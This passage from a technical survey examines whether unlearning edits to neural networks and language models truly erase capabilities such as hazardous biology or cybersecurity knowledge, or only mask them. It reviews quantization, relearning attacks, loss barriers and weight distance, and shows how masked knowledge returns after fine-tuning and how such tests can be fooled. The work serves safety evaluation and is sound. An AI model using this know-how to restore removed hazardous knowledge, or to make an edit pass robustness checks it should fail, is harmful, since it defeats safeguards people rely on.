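$$\Delta = \frac{\max \lvert w \rvert}{2^{N-1}},$$

where $\max \lvert w \rvert$ is the largest weight in the group. In their example the largest weight is 200, so the gap is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose that unlearning moves a weight by 1. If weights are spread evenly between the rounded values, this changes the rounded weight about 4% of the time at 4 bits and 64% of the time at 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits therefore undoes most of the edit and leaves something close to a rounded copy of the original model.

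This directly supports the idea that a short weight distance goes with masking, but it also suggests an easy way to pass the test. When Zhang and colleagues made larger updates to selected parts of the model, the score on the novels after 4-bit rounding fell from 75.6 to 16.4. To survive rounding, an edit only has to move the weights far enough that they round to different values. The model could still hold the text in a form that some other procedure would recover.

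### Why recovery is so fast

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation based on a model's internal activations. They recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on the forget set and used principal component analysis to find the directions, or components, along which the activations vary most. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along the dominant components. Retraining reversed those changes first, often by more than 90%, while changes along the minor components were more likely to last.

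Their theory starts from a simplified model of training, in which small changes to the weights have a linear effect on the activations. It also assumes that a training step on one text shifts the activations on every other text by the same amount. If $g$ is the gradient of the unlearning loss with respect to the activations, a step then shifts them by a multiple of $-g$. The average squared shift along component $v_k$ is proportional to

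$$v_k^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}[g g^{\top}]\,v_k \approx \alpha_k \sigma_k^2,$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that component and $\alpha_k$ is a positive constant. The approximation on the right requires the gradients to vary along roughly the same directions as the activations. Under these assumptions, unlearning makes its largest changes along the dominant components.

For retraining, Xiao and colleagues also assume that the new text has the same dominant components as the forget set. The share of the change along component $k$ that $T$ steps of retraining reverse is then

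$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\sigma_k^2 T},$$

for some constant $c > 0$. Suppose that one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2% of the change along the second. To reach 90% there as well, it would need 100 times as many steps.

The closed gate in the toy model, which training on any one fact helps to open, is an extreme case of this.

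The assumptions are rough, because if a step shifted the activations on every text equally, unlearning would disturb the retain set as much as the forget set. Xiao and colleagues say the linear approximation is only a first one, suited to small edits, and argue that the main pattern would hold under moderate departures from it.

They also tested the idea by changing where unlearning acts. Their method removes the average activation and the leading components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, which pushes the edit towards the minor components. As a control, they removed the same number of middle-ranked or random directions. On a test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, accuracy after retraining was 31.6% when they removed the leading components, 36.9% for the middle ones and 37.6% for random ones. On the biology test, the figures were 26.4%, 29.3% and 29.7% in the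 same order.

These differences support the theory, but they are modest. Xiao and colleagues put more weight on how much accuracy rose during retraining. On the cybersecurity test, it rose 5.7 points for their method and more than 17 for the controls. However, the controls started at about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so some of their rise may just be a return to chance. Adding the method alone to RMU also did little, lowering cybersecurity test accuracy after retraining from 54.6% to 53.9%. The larger gains came when they combined it with an earlier technique that filters dominant directions out of the gradients.

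The theory concerns only how quickly changes to a model's activations reverse, so an edit confined to minor components could still be a mask.

### How a recovery test can mislead

A capability may fail to return because the evaluator did not try hard enough. RepNoise is a defence that adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful text to stop fine-tuning from restoring them. When Deeb and Roger searched more widely than usual over training settings for a RepNoise model, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. They also note that their test might fail if an edit hid each fact in a different part of the network, because uncovering some facts would then not help recover the rest. A geometric diagnostic that correctly labelled such a model as masked would seem to be wrong.

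A model can also appear to resist relearning because its general abilities have collapsed. In Che and colleagues' experiments, only one method, TAR, withstood most of the fine-tuning, with just one of nine attacks raising its score by more than 10 points. But the TAR models often had trouble writing fluently, and they scored 0.12 on a test of long answers, compared with 0.78 for the original model. Evaluators therefore need to measure general ability alongside recovery, as *TamperBench* (2026) does by testing a model's harmfulness and usefulness after tampering.

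A collapsed model may appear to recover forgotten knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a version of Zephyr 7B that gradient ascent had badly damaged. Retraining raised its accuracy on the forget set by about 17 points and its general accuracy from 26% to 55%. Because the training had partly repaired a broken model, the gain on the forget set is poor evidence of masking. Three collapsed versions of Llama 3.1 8B stayed collapsed and regained at most about one point.

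Finally, a model may improve because it has learned something other than the forgotten knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer earns 46% on WMDP-Bio, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also trained some of their filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, which often raised the models' scores even though false documents should not teach correct answers. They suspect that the documents made the models better at exploiting patterns in the test.

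## Loss barriers and what they say about a model's mechanism

Relearning tests take time because someone has to retrain every edited model, ideally on several kinds of text and alongside a reference model. A loss barrier is much faster to measure because it requires no training. The evaluator blends the weights of two models in different proportions and checks whether the blends still work. If they fail, there is a barrier between the two models, which may be doing the same task in different ways. A barrier between the original and edited models could therefore mean that the safety edit changed how the model works and didn't just cover up an answer.

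### How to measure a barrier

The measurement has four steps:

1. Take two models with the same architecture and write the weights of each as one long list, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$.
2. Blend the lists at evenly spaced points on the straight line between them, $\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_1 + t\,\theta_2$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1.
3. Measure each blend's loss $L$ on a chosen dataset $D$.
4. Compare each blend's loss with the same proportional mix of the two models' own losses, and take the largest excess.

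In symbols, the height of the barrier is

$$B(\theta_1, \theta_2) = \max_{0 \le t \le 1}\Big[L(D;\theta(t)) - (1-t)\,L(D;\theta_1) - t\,L(D;\theta_2)\Big].$$

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, use 30 blends and treat a rise in error of less than 2 percentage points as no barrier. They measure the rise by subtracting the plain average of the two models' errors, not the proportional mix, from the highest error along the path. This makes no difference when the models perform equally well, but a safety edit makes them perform very differently on the forget set. In the earlier example, the loss there climbs in a straight line from 0.5 to 6.0, so the plain average is 3.25. Applied to this loss, the plain-average formula gives a barrier of 2.75, while the formula above gives zero.

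A path between two models can also bend. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, used the quadratic curve

$$\theta(t) = s^2\,\theta_1 + 2st\,\theta_{12} + t^2\,\theta_2, \qquad s = 1-t,$$

where $\theta_{12}$ is a third set of weights that pulls the path sideways. Training chooses $\theta_{12}$. At each step, the researcher draws a random $t$ between 0 and 1, computes the blend at that point and measures its loss on some training data. Gradient descent then adjusts $\theta_{12}$ to lower that loss, while the two end models stay fixed. By the chain rule, the gradient for $\theta_{12}$ is the blend's own gradient multiplied by $2st$, so points near the middle of the path count most. People often call $\theta_{12}$ the midpoint, but the curve does not usually pass through it. Halfway along, the weights are half $\theta_{12}$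 and a quarter of each end model.

The straight path between two models depends only on the models themselves, whereas a curved path is found by searching for low loss. The curve also depends on the data used in the search, so it may have low loss on one dataset and high loss on another.

### Which models have barriers between them

Garipov and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting weights. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the error of one standard network rose to 90%, no better than guessing, in the middle of the straight path between the two networks. Along the curves they trained, the error stayed nearly constant. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues independently found similar curves by adapting a method from quantum chemistry in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018).

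Frankle and colleagues asked how little two training runs must differ before a barrier appears on the straight path between them. They trained two copies of a network from identical starting weights on the same images, varying only the order of the images and the random crops and flips applied to them. For every network except the smallest, error on the straight path between the trained copies rose to the level of guessing. But if they trained a single network for a while before copying it, the barrier disappeared. This took the first 3% of training for a small residual network on CIFAR-10 and about 20% for a larger one on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs.

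Fine-tuning starts long after that point. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned copies of an ImageNet-pretrained network on chest X-rays, clip art and sketches. Two copies fine-tuned on the same task had no barrier between them, but two networks trained from scratch did, even when they started from the same random weights. Most safety edits are a form of fine-tuning, so we should expect no barrier between the original and edited models on data that both handle well, whatever the edit did to the unwanted capability.

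### Aligning neurons before a comparison

Some barriers arise only because two networks store their neurons in a different order, even though the networks work in exactly the same way. For example, a network can compute $|x|$ with two ReLU neurons by adding $\max(x, 0)$ and $\max(-x, 0)$. If the neurons have incoming weights of 1 and $-1$ in one copy and $-1$ and 1 in another, the copies agree on every input. Halfway between them, both weights are 0, so the blended network outputs 0 for every input.

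Any layer allows the same trick. If $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are the weights and biases of layer $\ell$, and $P$ is a matrix that reorders its neurons, then replacing the weights with

$$W'_\ell = P W_\ell, \qquad b'_\ell = P b_\ell, \qquad W'_{\ell+1} = W_{\ell+1} P^{\top}$$

leaves the network's outputs unchanged, because the next layer's connections move along with the neurons. This is called permutation symmetry. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, calculate that a three-layer network with 512 neurons per layer has about $10^{3498}$ equivalent orderings.

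Researchers try to put the neurons of two separately trained networks in the same order before comparing them. Activation matching runs both networks on the same inputs and pairs the neurons that respond most alike. Weight matching looks for the reordering $\pi$ that minimizes the distance $\lVert \theta_1 - \pi(\theta_2) \rVert$. Finding the best reordering is computationally intractable in general, so Ainsworth and colleagues improve the ordering one layer at a time until nothing changes. This usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes.

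After alignment, Ainsworth and colleagues found no barrier between independently trained residual networks on CIFAR-10, provided the networks were wide enough. On ImageNet, alignment cut the barrier by 67%. A remaining barrier is hard to interpret because there are too many orderings to check, so a better one may exist. Ainsworth and colleagues also report that their methods fail in some cases, including on narrow networks and networks early in training.

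Neuron alignment is probably less of a problem when comparing an original model with its edited copy, because ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to shuffle the neurons. It matters more when the reference model was trained separately. Transformers also have their own symmetries, which researchers are still working out, for example in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026).

### The conjecture about mechanisms

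Lubana and colleagues connect barriers to mechanisms through the shared invariances described earlier. To define an invariance exactly, let $\mathcal{A}_i^{\alpha}(D)$ be the dataset after an experimenter has set attribute $i$ of every input, such as the background, to the value $\alpha$. A model is invariant to that attribute if

$$L(D;\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\big[L(\mathcal{A}_i^{\alpha}(D);\theta)\big],$$

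where the average is over randomly chosen values. "Mechanism" here means which features of the input affect a model's performance. Two networks could therefore be mechanistically similar, with all the same invariances, and still carry out the computation with quite different internal circuits.

They first show that a curved low-loss path between two networks doesn't indicate whether their mechanisms are similar. If two networks both fit a dataset and have enough spare neurons, a continuous low-loss path always joins them, even if one relies on backgrounds and the other on shapes. The proof builds on an earlier theorem about networks with at least one more neuron per layer than they need to fit the data.

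A small example shows why spare neurons help. Suppose a network multiplies its input by $a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2$, and the correct multiplier is 1. One solution has $a = b = (1, 0)$ and another has $a = b = (-1, 0)$. Every weight is 0 at the middle of the straight path between them, so the network fails there. But the circular path $a = b = (\cos s, \sin s)$ gives a multiplier of $\cos^2 s + \sin^2 s = 1$ everywhere. Without the second neuron, every continuous path between the solutions would fail somewhere, because $a_1$ would have to pass through 0 on its way from 1 to $-1$, making the multiplier 0.

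Straight paths are more restrictive and may carry information about mechanisms. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two models must be mechanistically dissimilar if both have low loss on a dataset and a barrier remains on the straight path between them after allowing for symmetries such as the order of neurons.

They support this with an analysis of networks that have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, all with the same positive output weight. In these networks, a straight path between two perfect solutions has no loss barrier only if each neuron switches on for the same inputs in both. Suppose that for some input a neuron receives 2 in one model and $-2$ in the other. Its outputs are 2 and 0, which average to 1. Halfway along the path, where the two models' weights are averaged, the neuron receives 0 and outputs 0. No other neuron can make up the shortfall, because a ReLU neuron with averaged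 weights never outputs more than the average of its two original outputs. The network's output is therefore too low, and the loss rises.

The rest of the argument concerns how complex an attribute's relation to the correct label is. A simple attribute might indicate the label with one threshold, while with a complex one the label alternates several times as the attribute's value increases. Neurons that detect a simple attribute switch on at a different rate from neurons that detect a complex one, so reordering the neurons cannot match them. Two models that rely on attributes of different complexity must therefore have a barrier between them.

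However, this theorem is the converse of the conjecture. It proves that a difference in mechanism implies a barrier, but an evaluator who has found a barrier needs to know whether it implies a difference in mechanism. The analysis shows that networks whose neurons switch on for the same inputs have a path between them without a loss barrier, but it does not prove that networks with the same invariances must have neurons that match in this way. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) nevertheless describes the conjecture as proved.

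### Classifiers trained with a shortcut

The experimental support comes from image classifiers. Lubana and colleagues added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs and made its position depend on the class, so a network could learn the class from the box without recognizing the object. They trained some networks with this cue and some without it, then tested each on images with the correct cue, no cue, a randomly placed cue, and the correct cue on an unrelated photograph.

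The straight paths between the two kinds of network had loss barriers, even after activation matching. Low-loss curves between them were easy to find, but the models on these curves responded differently to the altered images, so the mechanism changed along the curves.

A second experiment is closer to a safety edit. The researchers took networks that relied on the box and fine-tuned them on photographs without boxes. The outcome depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. With a small or medium rate, there was usually no barrier between the fine-tuned network and the original on images with the box, and the fine-tuned network still relied on the box. With a large rate, a barrier appeared and the network stopped relying on the box.

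This fits the conjecture, but the learning rate affected more than the mechanism. A large rate distorts what a network learned in its original training and makes fine-tuning behave much like training from scratch. Lubana and colleagues found that, with only 2,500 clean images, a large rate reduced reliance on the cue but often gave poor accuracy on ordinary photographs. The barrier may therefore partly reflect general disruption to the network.

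The one exception was when the box had predicted the class perfectly during the original training, in which case a barrier appeared even with a small fine-tuning rate. Those networks had learned nothing useful about the photographs themselves, so they had to learn a new way to classify them.

### Building a barrier on purpose

If a barrier implies a different mechanism, then forcing a barrier to appear might be a way to change the mechanism. This is the idea behind connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), which Lubana and colleagues designed to stop a model from relying on a cue. Let $\theta_C$ be the weights of the original network, $D_C$ the data with cues and $D_{NC}$ a small set of clean data. CBFT looks for weights $\theta$ that minimize

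$$L(D_{NC};\theta) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_t\,\big|\,1 - L(D_C;\theta(t))\,\big| \;+\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert \bar r_k(D_C) - \bar r_k(D_{NC}) \big\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta(t)$ lies on the straight line between $\theta$ and $\theta_C$. The first term teaches the network to classify clean images. The second builds the barrier by pushing the loss on the path towards 1, with most of the sampled points near the middle. In the third, $K$ is the number of classes and $\bar r_k$ is the average activation in the network's last hidden layer for class $k$. This term makes those averages similar with and without the cue, which encourages invariance.

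The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 80% of the original training images had the cue. A network that ignores the cue should score about the same in the first three columns and about 10% in the last, where only the cue indicates the label.

| Fine-tuning method | No cue | Correct cue | Random cue | Correct cue, unrelated photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 71.3 | 97.7 | 37.6 | 63.6 |
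| CBFT | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 9.7 |
| CBFT without the invariance term | 69.3 | 64.8 | 68.1 | 9.7 |
| CBFT without the barrier term | 71.6 | 89.9 | 66.3 | 23.5 |

CBFT raised accuracy with a random cue from 37.6% to 69.5%. Most of this gain did not need the barrier term, since the invariance term reached 66.3% without it (last row). The barrier term made more difference to whether the network kept using the box. Without it, the network still did much better with a correct cue than with no cue.

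The results were less clear on two other datasets. On CIFAR-100, CBFT raised accuracy on images with a random cue from 11.4% to 23.0%. But the fine-tuned model scored 69.3% with the correct cue and only 34.6% with none, so it still relied heavily on the cue.

The third dataset, Dominoes, joins each CIFAR-10 photograph to a picture of clothing that serves as the cue. On this dataset, CBFT without the invariance term scored 71.3% with no cue and 20.1% with the correct cue. Lubana and colleagues explain that a network can create the barrier by learning to use the cue backwards, so that the cue steers it away from the right answer. The network must still detect the cue to do this. This result is worrying for someone who wants to remove a capability, because training produced a barrier and a large change in behaviour while the network kept the information it was supposed to ignore.

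Even the successful CIFAR-10 result is evidence of invariance to the cue, not erasure. The four test sets measure whether a network currently responds to the cue, but not how quickly it would start using the cue again if retrained on images with boxes. Siddiqui and colleagues have since applied CBFT to unlearning, where relearning tests can address this question.

### Text classifiers that differ only in their random seed

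Barriers can also appear between models that nobody tried to make different. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied copies of BERT, an early transformer, fine-tuned on the same data with only the random seed changed. The seed set the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer.

In one task, the model had to decide whether one sentence implies another. "The dog scared the cat" does not imply "The dog was scared by the cat", but a model that only checks for shared words may answer that it does. The copies formed two groups, with high barriers between them and low barriers within each. The smaller group tended to rely on shared words, while the larger one was more sensitive to sentence structure. Measuring the barriers on ordinary validation data was enough to find the groups, without any trick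 sentences. Similar groups appeared in a task about duplicate questions, but in a third task, on judging grammar, unusual copies were extremely rare.

To sort the copies, they used a stricter measure called the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier on any section of the straight path. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points is 1.0, 0.2, 1.0, 0.2 and 1.0. The ordinary barrier is zero, because the loss never exceeds that of the end models. But the convexity gap is 0.8, because the loss rises from 0.2 to 1.0 between the two low points.

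Groups based on the convexity gap predicted performance on the trick sentences much better than sharpness did. This supports a link between barriers and mechanisms in language models, but it is unclear how much the barrier itself contributed, because plain weight distance behaved similarly and the two groups also differed in their accuracy on ordinary sentences. When Juneja and colleagues tried to align the copies by reordering their neurons, the best ordering they found was the original one.

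These results are an exception to the pattern Neyshabur and colleagues found in image classifiers. Starting from the same pretrained weights makes a barrier less likely but does not rule one out.

### What a barrier implies about a safety edit

The conjecture applies only when both models have low loss on the dataset, so it does not apply to the forget set, where a successfully edited model has high loss by design. It can apply to the retain set, but a barrier there is evidence about how the model performs the tasks it was meant to keep. An edit that reorganizes a model's general question-answering could produce a barrier on the retain set even if the model's knowledge of pathogens remains in its weights. An edit that deletes one date and changes nothing else probably would not produce a barrier there, even though it erased knowledge.

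The absence of a barrier does not prove that two models share a mechanism. Lubana and colleagues give a counterexample in linear regression. Suppose the shape $x_1$ and the background $x_2$ always have the same value in the training data, and the correct output is that value. One model outputs $x_1$ and another outputs $x_2$. A blend of the two models outputs $(1-t)\,x_1 + t\,x_2$, which is correct for every $t$, so there is no barrier. But if an experimenter changes only the backgrounds, the first model still works and the second fails. The researchers expect such cases to be rare in practice, because ordinary training tends to make a network use all the equally simple cues available. A safety edit is not ordinary training on the same data, though, so it is unclear how far this expectation applies to edited models.

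A missing barrier is also weak evidence because it is common after fine-tuning. If 95% of masking edits and 90% of erasing edits left no barrier on the retain set, an evaluator who found no barrier should raise the probability of masking from 50% to only about 51%. These percentages are invented, but the same reasoning holds whenever both kinds of edit usually leave no barrier.

A barrier would be more surprising, but it could have several causes besides a deep edit. Two models trained separately on the same hazardous text could easily have a barrier between them, even though both would know the material. A high learning rate can create one by disrupting the model generally. Someone could even create one deliberately by shuffling the edited model's neurons, which would change none of its answers. Aligning the two models' neurons should reveal the shuffling in most cases, but if a barrier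 remains, alignment cannot rule out the other two causes.

Evaluators can check for disruption by fine-tuning another copy of the original model on harmless text, with the same learning rate and number of steps as the edit. If there is also a barrier between that copy and the original, the training settings are enough to explain it. If only the edited model has a barrier, the edit probably changed how the model handles the data used to measure it. Evaluators would still need a relearning test to find out whether the unwanted capability survived.

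## Barriers, weight distance and the location of changes in unlearned models

A geometric measurement is easiest to judge when researchers also run a relearning test on the same edited models. Siddiqui and colleagues did both with image classifiers that had unlearned particular photographs. Networks that had moved further from their original weights resisted relearning better, and distance predicted this resistance more reliably than loss barriers did. In language models, however, Chen and colleagues found that distance predicted recovery poorly, and they argue that the choice of which weights to change matters more.

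### Unusual photographs that came back

Siddiqui and colleagues mainly used ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. The forget set contained 500 photographs, either all of airplanes or drawn from every class.

A network can recognize a typical airplane without having trained on that particular picture, so a reference model scores nearly 100% on a forget set of typical airplanes, leaving nothing to recover. The researchers therefore chose the most atypical photographs, which networks tend to get wrong unless they have trained on them. The reference model scored just under 50% on these.

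The researchers tried several unlearning methods, each for 100 epochs (passes through the data). SCRUB, for example, trains the network to agree with the original on the retain set and to disagree with it on the forget set. Random relabeling gives each forgotten photograph a new random label at every step. They then fine-tuned the unlearned networks for 10 epochs on the retain set, sometimes adding 10 or 100 of the forgotten photographs, and tested them on forgotten photographs left out of the fine-tuning.

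SCRUB, random relabeling and circuit breaking all lowered accuracy on the forget set to around 50%, close to the reference model's. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone then raised it to nearly 100%. The same fine-tuning left the reference model at about 50%, so the retain photographs cannot have taught the networks to recognize the unusual photographs in the forget set. The gap of about 50 points is very strong evidence of masking.

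The result also held when the forget set came from all ten classes, and the methods ranked in the same order. Recovery was somewhat weaker when the researchers replaced the retain set with photographs the network had never seen. Training data seems especially effective at bringing back other training data.

A common privacy test, the membership inference attack, did not detect any of this. The attack uses a network's loss to infer whether a photograph was in its training data. It was right 51.6% of the time on the SCRUB network and 52.2% on the reference model, compared with 50% for guessing. This was a simple version of the attack, and a more sophisticated one might have done better.

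Quantization also failed to reveal the masked photographs. Rounding the weights did not change accuracy on the forget set until about 8 bits, when the networks collapsed. A model can therefore pass the quantization test and still fail a relearning test completely. Siddiqui and colleagues suspect that quantization works on language models because those models have so many more weights, each of which moves very little during unlearning.

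### Barriers and distance in the same networks

Siddiqui and colleagues measured accuracy along the straight path from the original network to each unlearned one. The SCRUB network had no barrier. The reference model had a high one, even though it was trained from the same random initial weights as the original. Two methods with some resistance to relearning also had barriers. Both fine-tune on the retain set, one with strong weight decay and the other with a penalty that pushes many weights towards zero.

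Weight distance ranked the methods in much the same order as the barriers did. SCRUB, random relabeling and circuit breaking had barely moved the weights, while the two methods that penalize large weights had moved them further. Because the two measurements agreed, the researchers had to build networks in which the measurements would disagree.

To create a barrier, they adapted connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), the method designed to stop a classifier from relying on a cue. Their version keeps the loss low on the retain set while raising the loss at the midpoint between the new and original weights, on both the retain and forget sets. To increase weight distance, they used two simpler methods. The first adds a term to the training loss that rewards distance from the original weights. The second adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes on the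 retain set to repair the damage. With 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the network by about $0.02 \times \sqrt{11{,}000{,}000} \approx 66$.

CBFT produced a larger barrier than the other methods but moved the weights relatively little. On CIFAR-10, it resisted relearning less well than either distance method. Siddiqui and colleagues think this is because CBFT acts on the network's outputs and moves the weights only indirectly. They conclude that weight distance predicts resistance to relearning more reliably than barrier size does.

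This is a sensible way to separate the two measurements, but the conclusion depends heavily on one method. On CIFAR-100, CBFT showed significant resistance. It also helped on CIFAR-10 as a second stage after SCRUB or circuit breaking, as did the distance reward. And the distance reward was not dependable itself. When the researchers moved to ResNet-34, a network of about 21 million weights, and kept the settings they had chosen for ResNet-18, it became easy to reverse. (The same appendix also lists it among the resistant methods, so it is unclear how badly it failed.)

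Some of the weight distance in these networks may also have had no effect on what they computed. A ResNet normalizes the signal after each convolutional layer, so shrinking that layer's weights has little effect on the network's output, much like the rescaling in the toy model. Weight decay shrinks weights, so it could have produced some of this distance.

### The cost in test accuracy

The methods that resisted relearning best also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test photographs. The table compares weight decay with the noise method on CIFAR-10, where retraining used only the retain set.

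| Method | Epochs of unlearning | Forget accuracy before retraining | Forget accuracy after retraining | Test accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% |
| Weight decay | 30 | 77.8% | 93.6% | 93.2% |
| Weight decay | 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% | 92.8% |
| Noise, then repair | 1 | 43.5% | 61.1% | 90.1% |
| Noise, then repair | 100 | 45.8% | 58.6% | 89.6% |

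The noise method made the network resistant in only one epoch, while weight decay needed nearly all of its 100. But noise reduced accuracy more. Before any retraining, the network in the last row scored 86.0% on test photographs, compared with 93.8% for a network that one epoch of weight decay had hardly changed. Retraining recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

Even the best result in the table is about 9 points above the reference model's 50%, so some trace of the forgotten photographs probably survived. The gap was wider on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs. After retraining, forget accuracy was 73.9% with the distance reward, 63.5% for the reference model and 93.4% for SCRUB. The model trained with the distance reward had a test accuracy of 84.3%, about 2 points below the other two.

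The noise method suggests why erasure might come with a larger weight distance. Noise damages everything the network has stored, and fine-tuning on the retain set rebuilds only what the network can learn from that data. Damaging a language model and repairing it by distillation works on the same principle. On this account, the damage removes the memory, and distance is a side effect. A method that moved the weights just as far without damaging the right information would then be no deeper than SCRUB.

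### Paths between two unlearned models

Siddiqui and colleagues studied paths from the original network to an edited one, while Cheng and Amiri mostly studied paths between two edited versions of the same original. The latter paths can show whether different runs of unlearning end up in the same region of weight space, but they don't measure how far either model has moved from the original.

Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the two unlearned models and $\phi(t)$ a straight or curved path between them. Cheng and Amiri call the models connected if, for every $t$ from 0 to 1,

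$$L(D_r;\phi(t)) \le (1-t)\,L(D_r;\theta_1) + t\,L(D_r;\theta_2),$$

$$L(D_f;\phi(t)) \ge (1-t)\,L(D_f;\theta_1) + t\,L(D_f;\theta_2).$$

So no model on the path may be unexpectedly bad on the retain set or unexpectedly good on the forget set.

They tested 16 points on each path and used benchmark scores in place of the loss. They defined the barrier as how much worse any point on the path was than the worse endpoint. Barriers on the retain set were usually tiny, so the table gives averages for the forget-set scores.

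| The two unlearning runs | Mean barrier | Maximum barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, different random seeds | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Both with curriculum learning | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Both with second-order optimization | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| One with curriculum learning, one without | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| One first-order, one second-order | 1.8 | 8.1 |

Two runs that differed only in their random seed usually ended in the same basin. The maximum barrier was nearly three times as high when only one run used curriculum learning, which presents the training examples in a planned order, or second-order optimization, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. This suggests that those runs had settled in different basins. A barrier here therefore reflects how the models were trained and doesn't measure which of them has forgotten more.

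A smooth path between two models can even be a sign that unlearning worked poorly. In experiments on facts about fictitious authors, the maximum barrier was 18.1 when a model with 1 billion parameters unlearned 1% of the authors, and 0.0 when an 8-billion-parameter model unlearned 10%. Cheng and Amiri report that unlearning was less effective in the smoother cases. If both endpoints still give the supposedly forgotten answers, a blend of the two has little left to recover.

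Forget sets of the same size also produced different barriers. Cheng and Amiri found a maximum barrier of 10.3 for a forget set known to be easy to unlearn and 18.5 for one known to be hard. They suggest using the barrier to estimate how hard a forget set is to unlearn, which is a more modest use than telling masking from erasure.

Cheng and Amiri found large privacy differences within one basin. Along one path between two models that had unlearned news articles, a privacy score for which 0 is ideal ranged from $-100$ to $+100$, while memorization and retained knowledge hardly changed. On a task about drug interactions, accuracy on the forget set was steady along the path, while accuracy on the retain set varied widely.

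### Paths to the original and to the reference model

Cheng and Amiri also tested blends along the straight path from the original model to an unlearned one. The blends behaved much like the original for a large part of the path, and strong forgetting appeared only near certain points. On news articles and books, the ability to repeat passages word for word faded before the ability to answer questions about them. Cheng and Amiri summarize the pattern as "suppress first, unlearn later" and see it as a geometric picture of how superficial unlearning arises.

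However, the unlearning run did not have to follow a straight line, so a position on this path does not correspond to a moment in training. The order may also reflect how fragile each ability is. Suppose an edit weakens a single memory so that the model gets each token right 95% of the time. It will still get a one-token answer right 95% of the time, but it will reproduce a 50-token passage perfectly only about 8% of the time ($0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$). An edit that steadily weakened one memory could therefore produce the same pattern without two stages.

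Other straight paths joined unlearned models to a reference model retrained without the forget set. Most unlearning methods had barriers in the forget-set scores along these paths, and only NPO had a smooth path. Cheng and Amiri conclude that NPO works by a mechanism similar to retraining and that the other methods do not.

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that a barrier between two models implies different mechanisms. The paper cites their work for the converse, that linearly connected models share a mechanism. Its conclusion about the other methods does infer different mechanisms from a barrier, as the conjecture allows, but it relies on forget-set scores, where the conjecture does not apply.

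*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* reports that NPO models relearn quickly, which is a further reason for doubt. An unlearned model can evidently retain knowledge even when a smooth path connects it to a model that lacks that knowledge.

The problem is even clearer with gradient ascent, which had smooth paths on the forget set to every other method. Cheng and Amiri read these paths as a sign that all the methods handle forgotten text in a similar way. But gradient ascent often wrecks the model, and blending a wrecked model with a working one could easily produce another model that fails on the forget set, whatever mechanism the working model uses.

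Cheng and Amiri averaged the weights of two unlearned models and three points on the curve between them. On a test of hazardous knowledge, the averaged model scored 21.5%, compared with 24.1% for a single NPO model. They count this as better forgetting, but random guessing among four answers would score 25%, so the single model had no room for meaningful improvement.

In the relearning test, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid the single model's forgetting, while the averaged model resisted relearning markedly better. Cheng and Amiri attribute this to the smoother loss landscape around the averaged model. The test had no reference model, so it cannot show whether averaging removed any knowledge or only made it harder to recover.

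### How distance misleads in language models

Random noise is the clearest example that Chen and colleagues give of a misleading distance. If every one of $N$ weights receives independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected distance is about

$$\lVert \theta_u - \theta_0 \rVert_2 \approx \sigma\sqrt{N}.$$

A large model can move far in weight space even if each weight barely changes. Chen and colleagues added noise with $\sigma = 0.004$ to roughly 10 billion weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which moved the model a distance of 404. Their own unlearning method moved the same model a similar distance, 443. But the noise removed almost none of the model's hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and accuracy on a test of that knowledge fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%.

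After fine-tuning on retain data, the noisy model scored 53.5%. An evaluator who looked only at weight distance and the lack of recovery would have called this edit robust, although the model had never forgotten anything.

Adding noise and then fine-tuning on retain data is also nearly the same method that Siddiqui and colleagues used to remove most of a small classifier's memory of 500 unusual photographs, but hazardous knowledge in the language model largely survived it. The noise may have been too weak relative to the language model's weights, or knowledge spread across many documents may be harder to damage than a memorized picture. In either case, no single distance threshold identifies deep edits in every model.

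The reference model is another argument against judging an edit's depth by weight distance. Chen and colleagues used versions of Llama 3.2 1B fine-tuned on information about fictitious authors. The reference model had the same pretraining but was fine-tuned without 10% of the authors, and its weight distance from the original model was only 3.3. Selective pruning, an earlier method that switches off neurons that respond more to the forget set than to the retain set, moved the model by 120.

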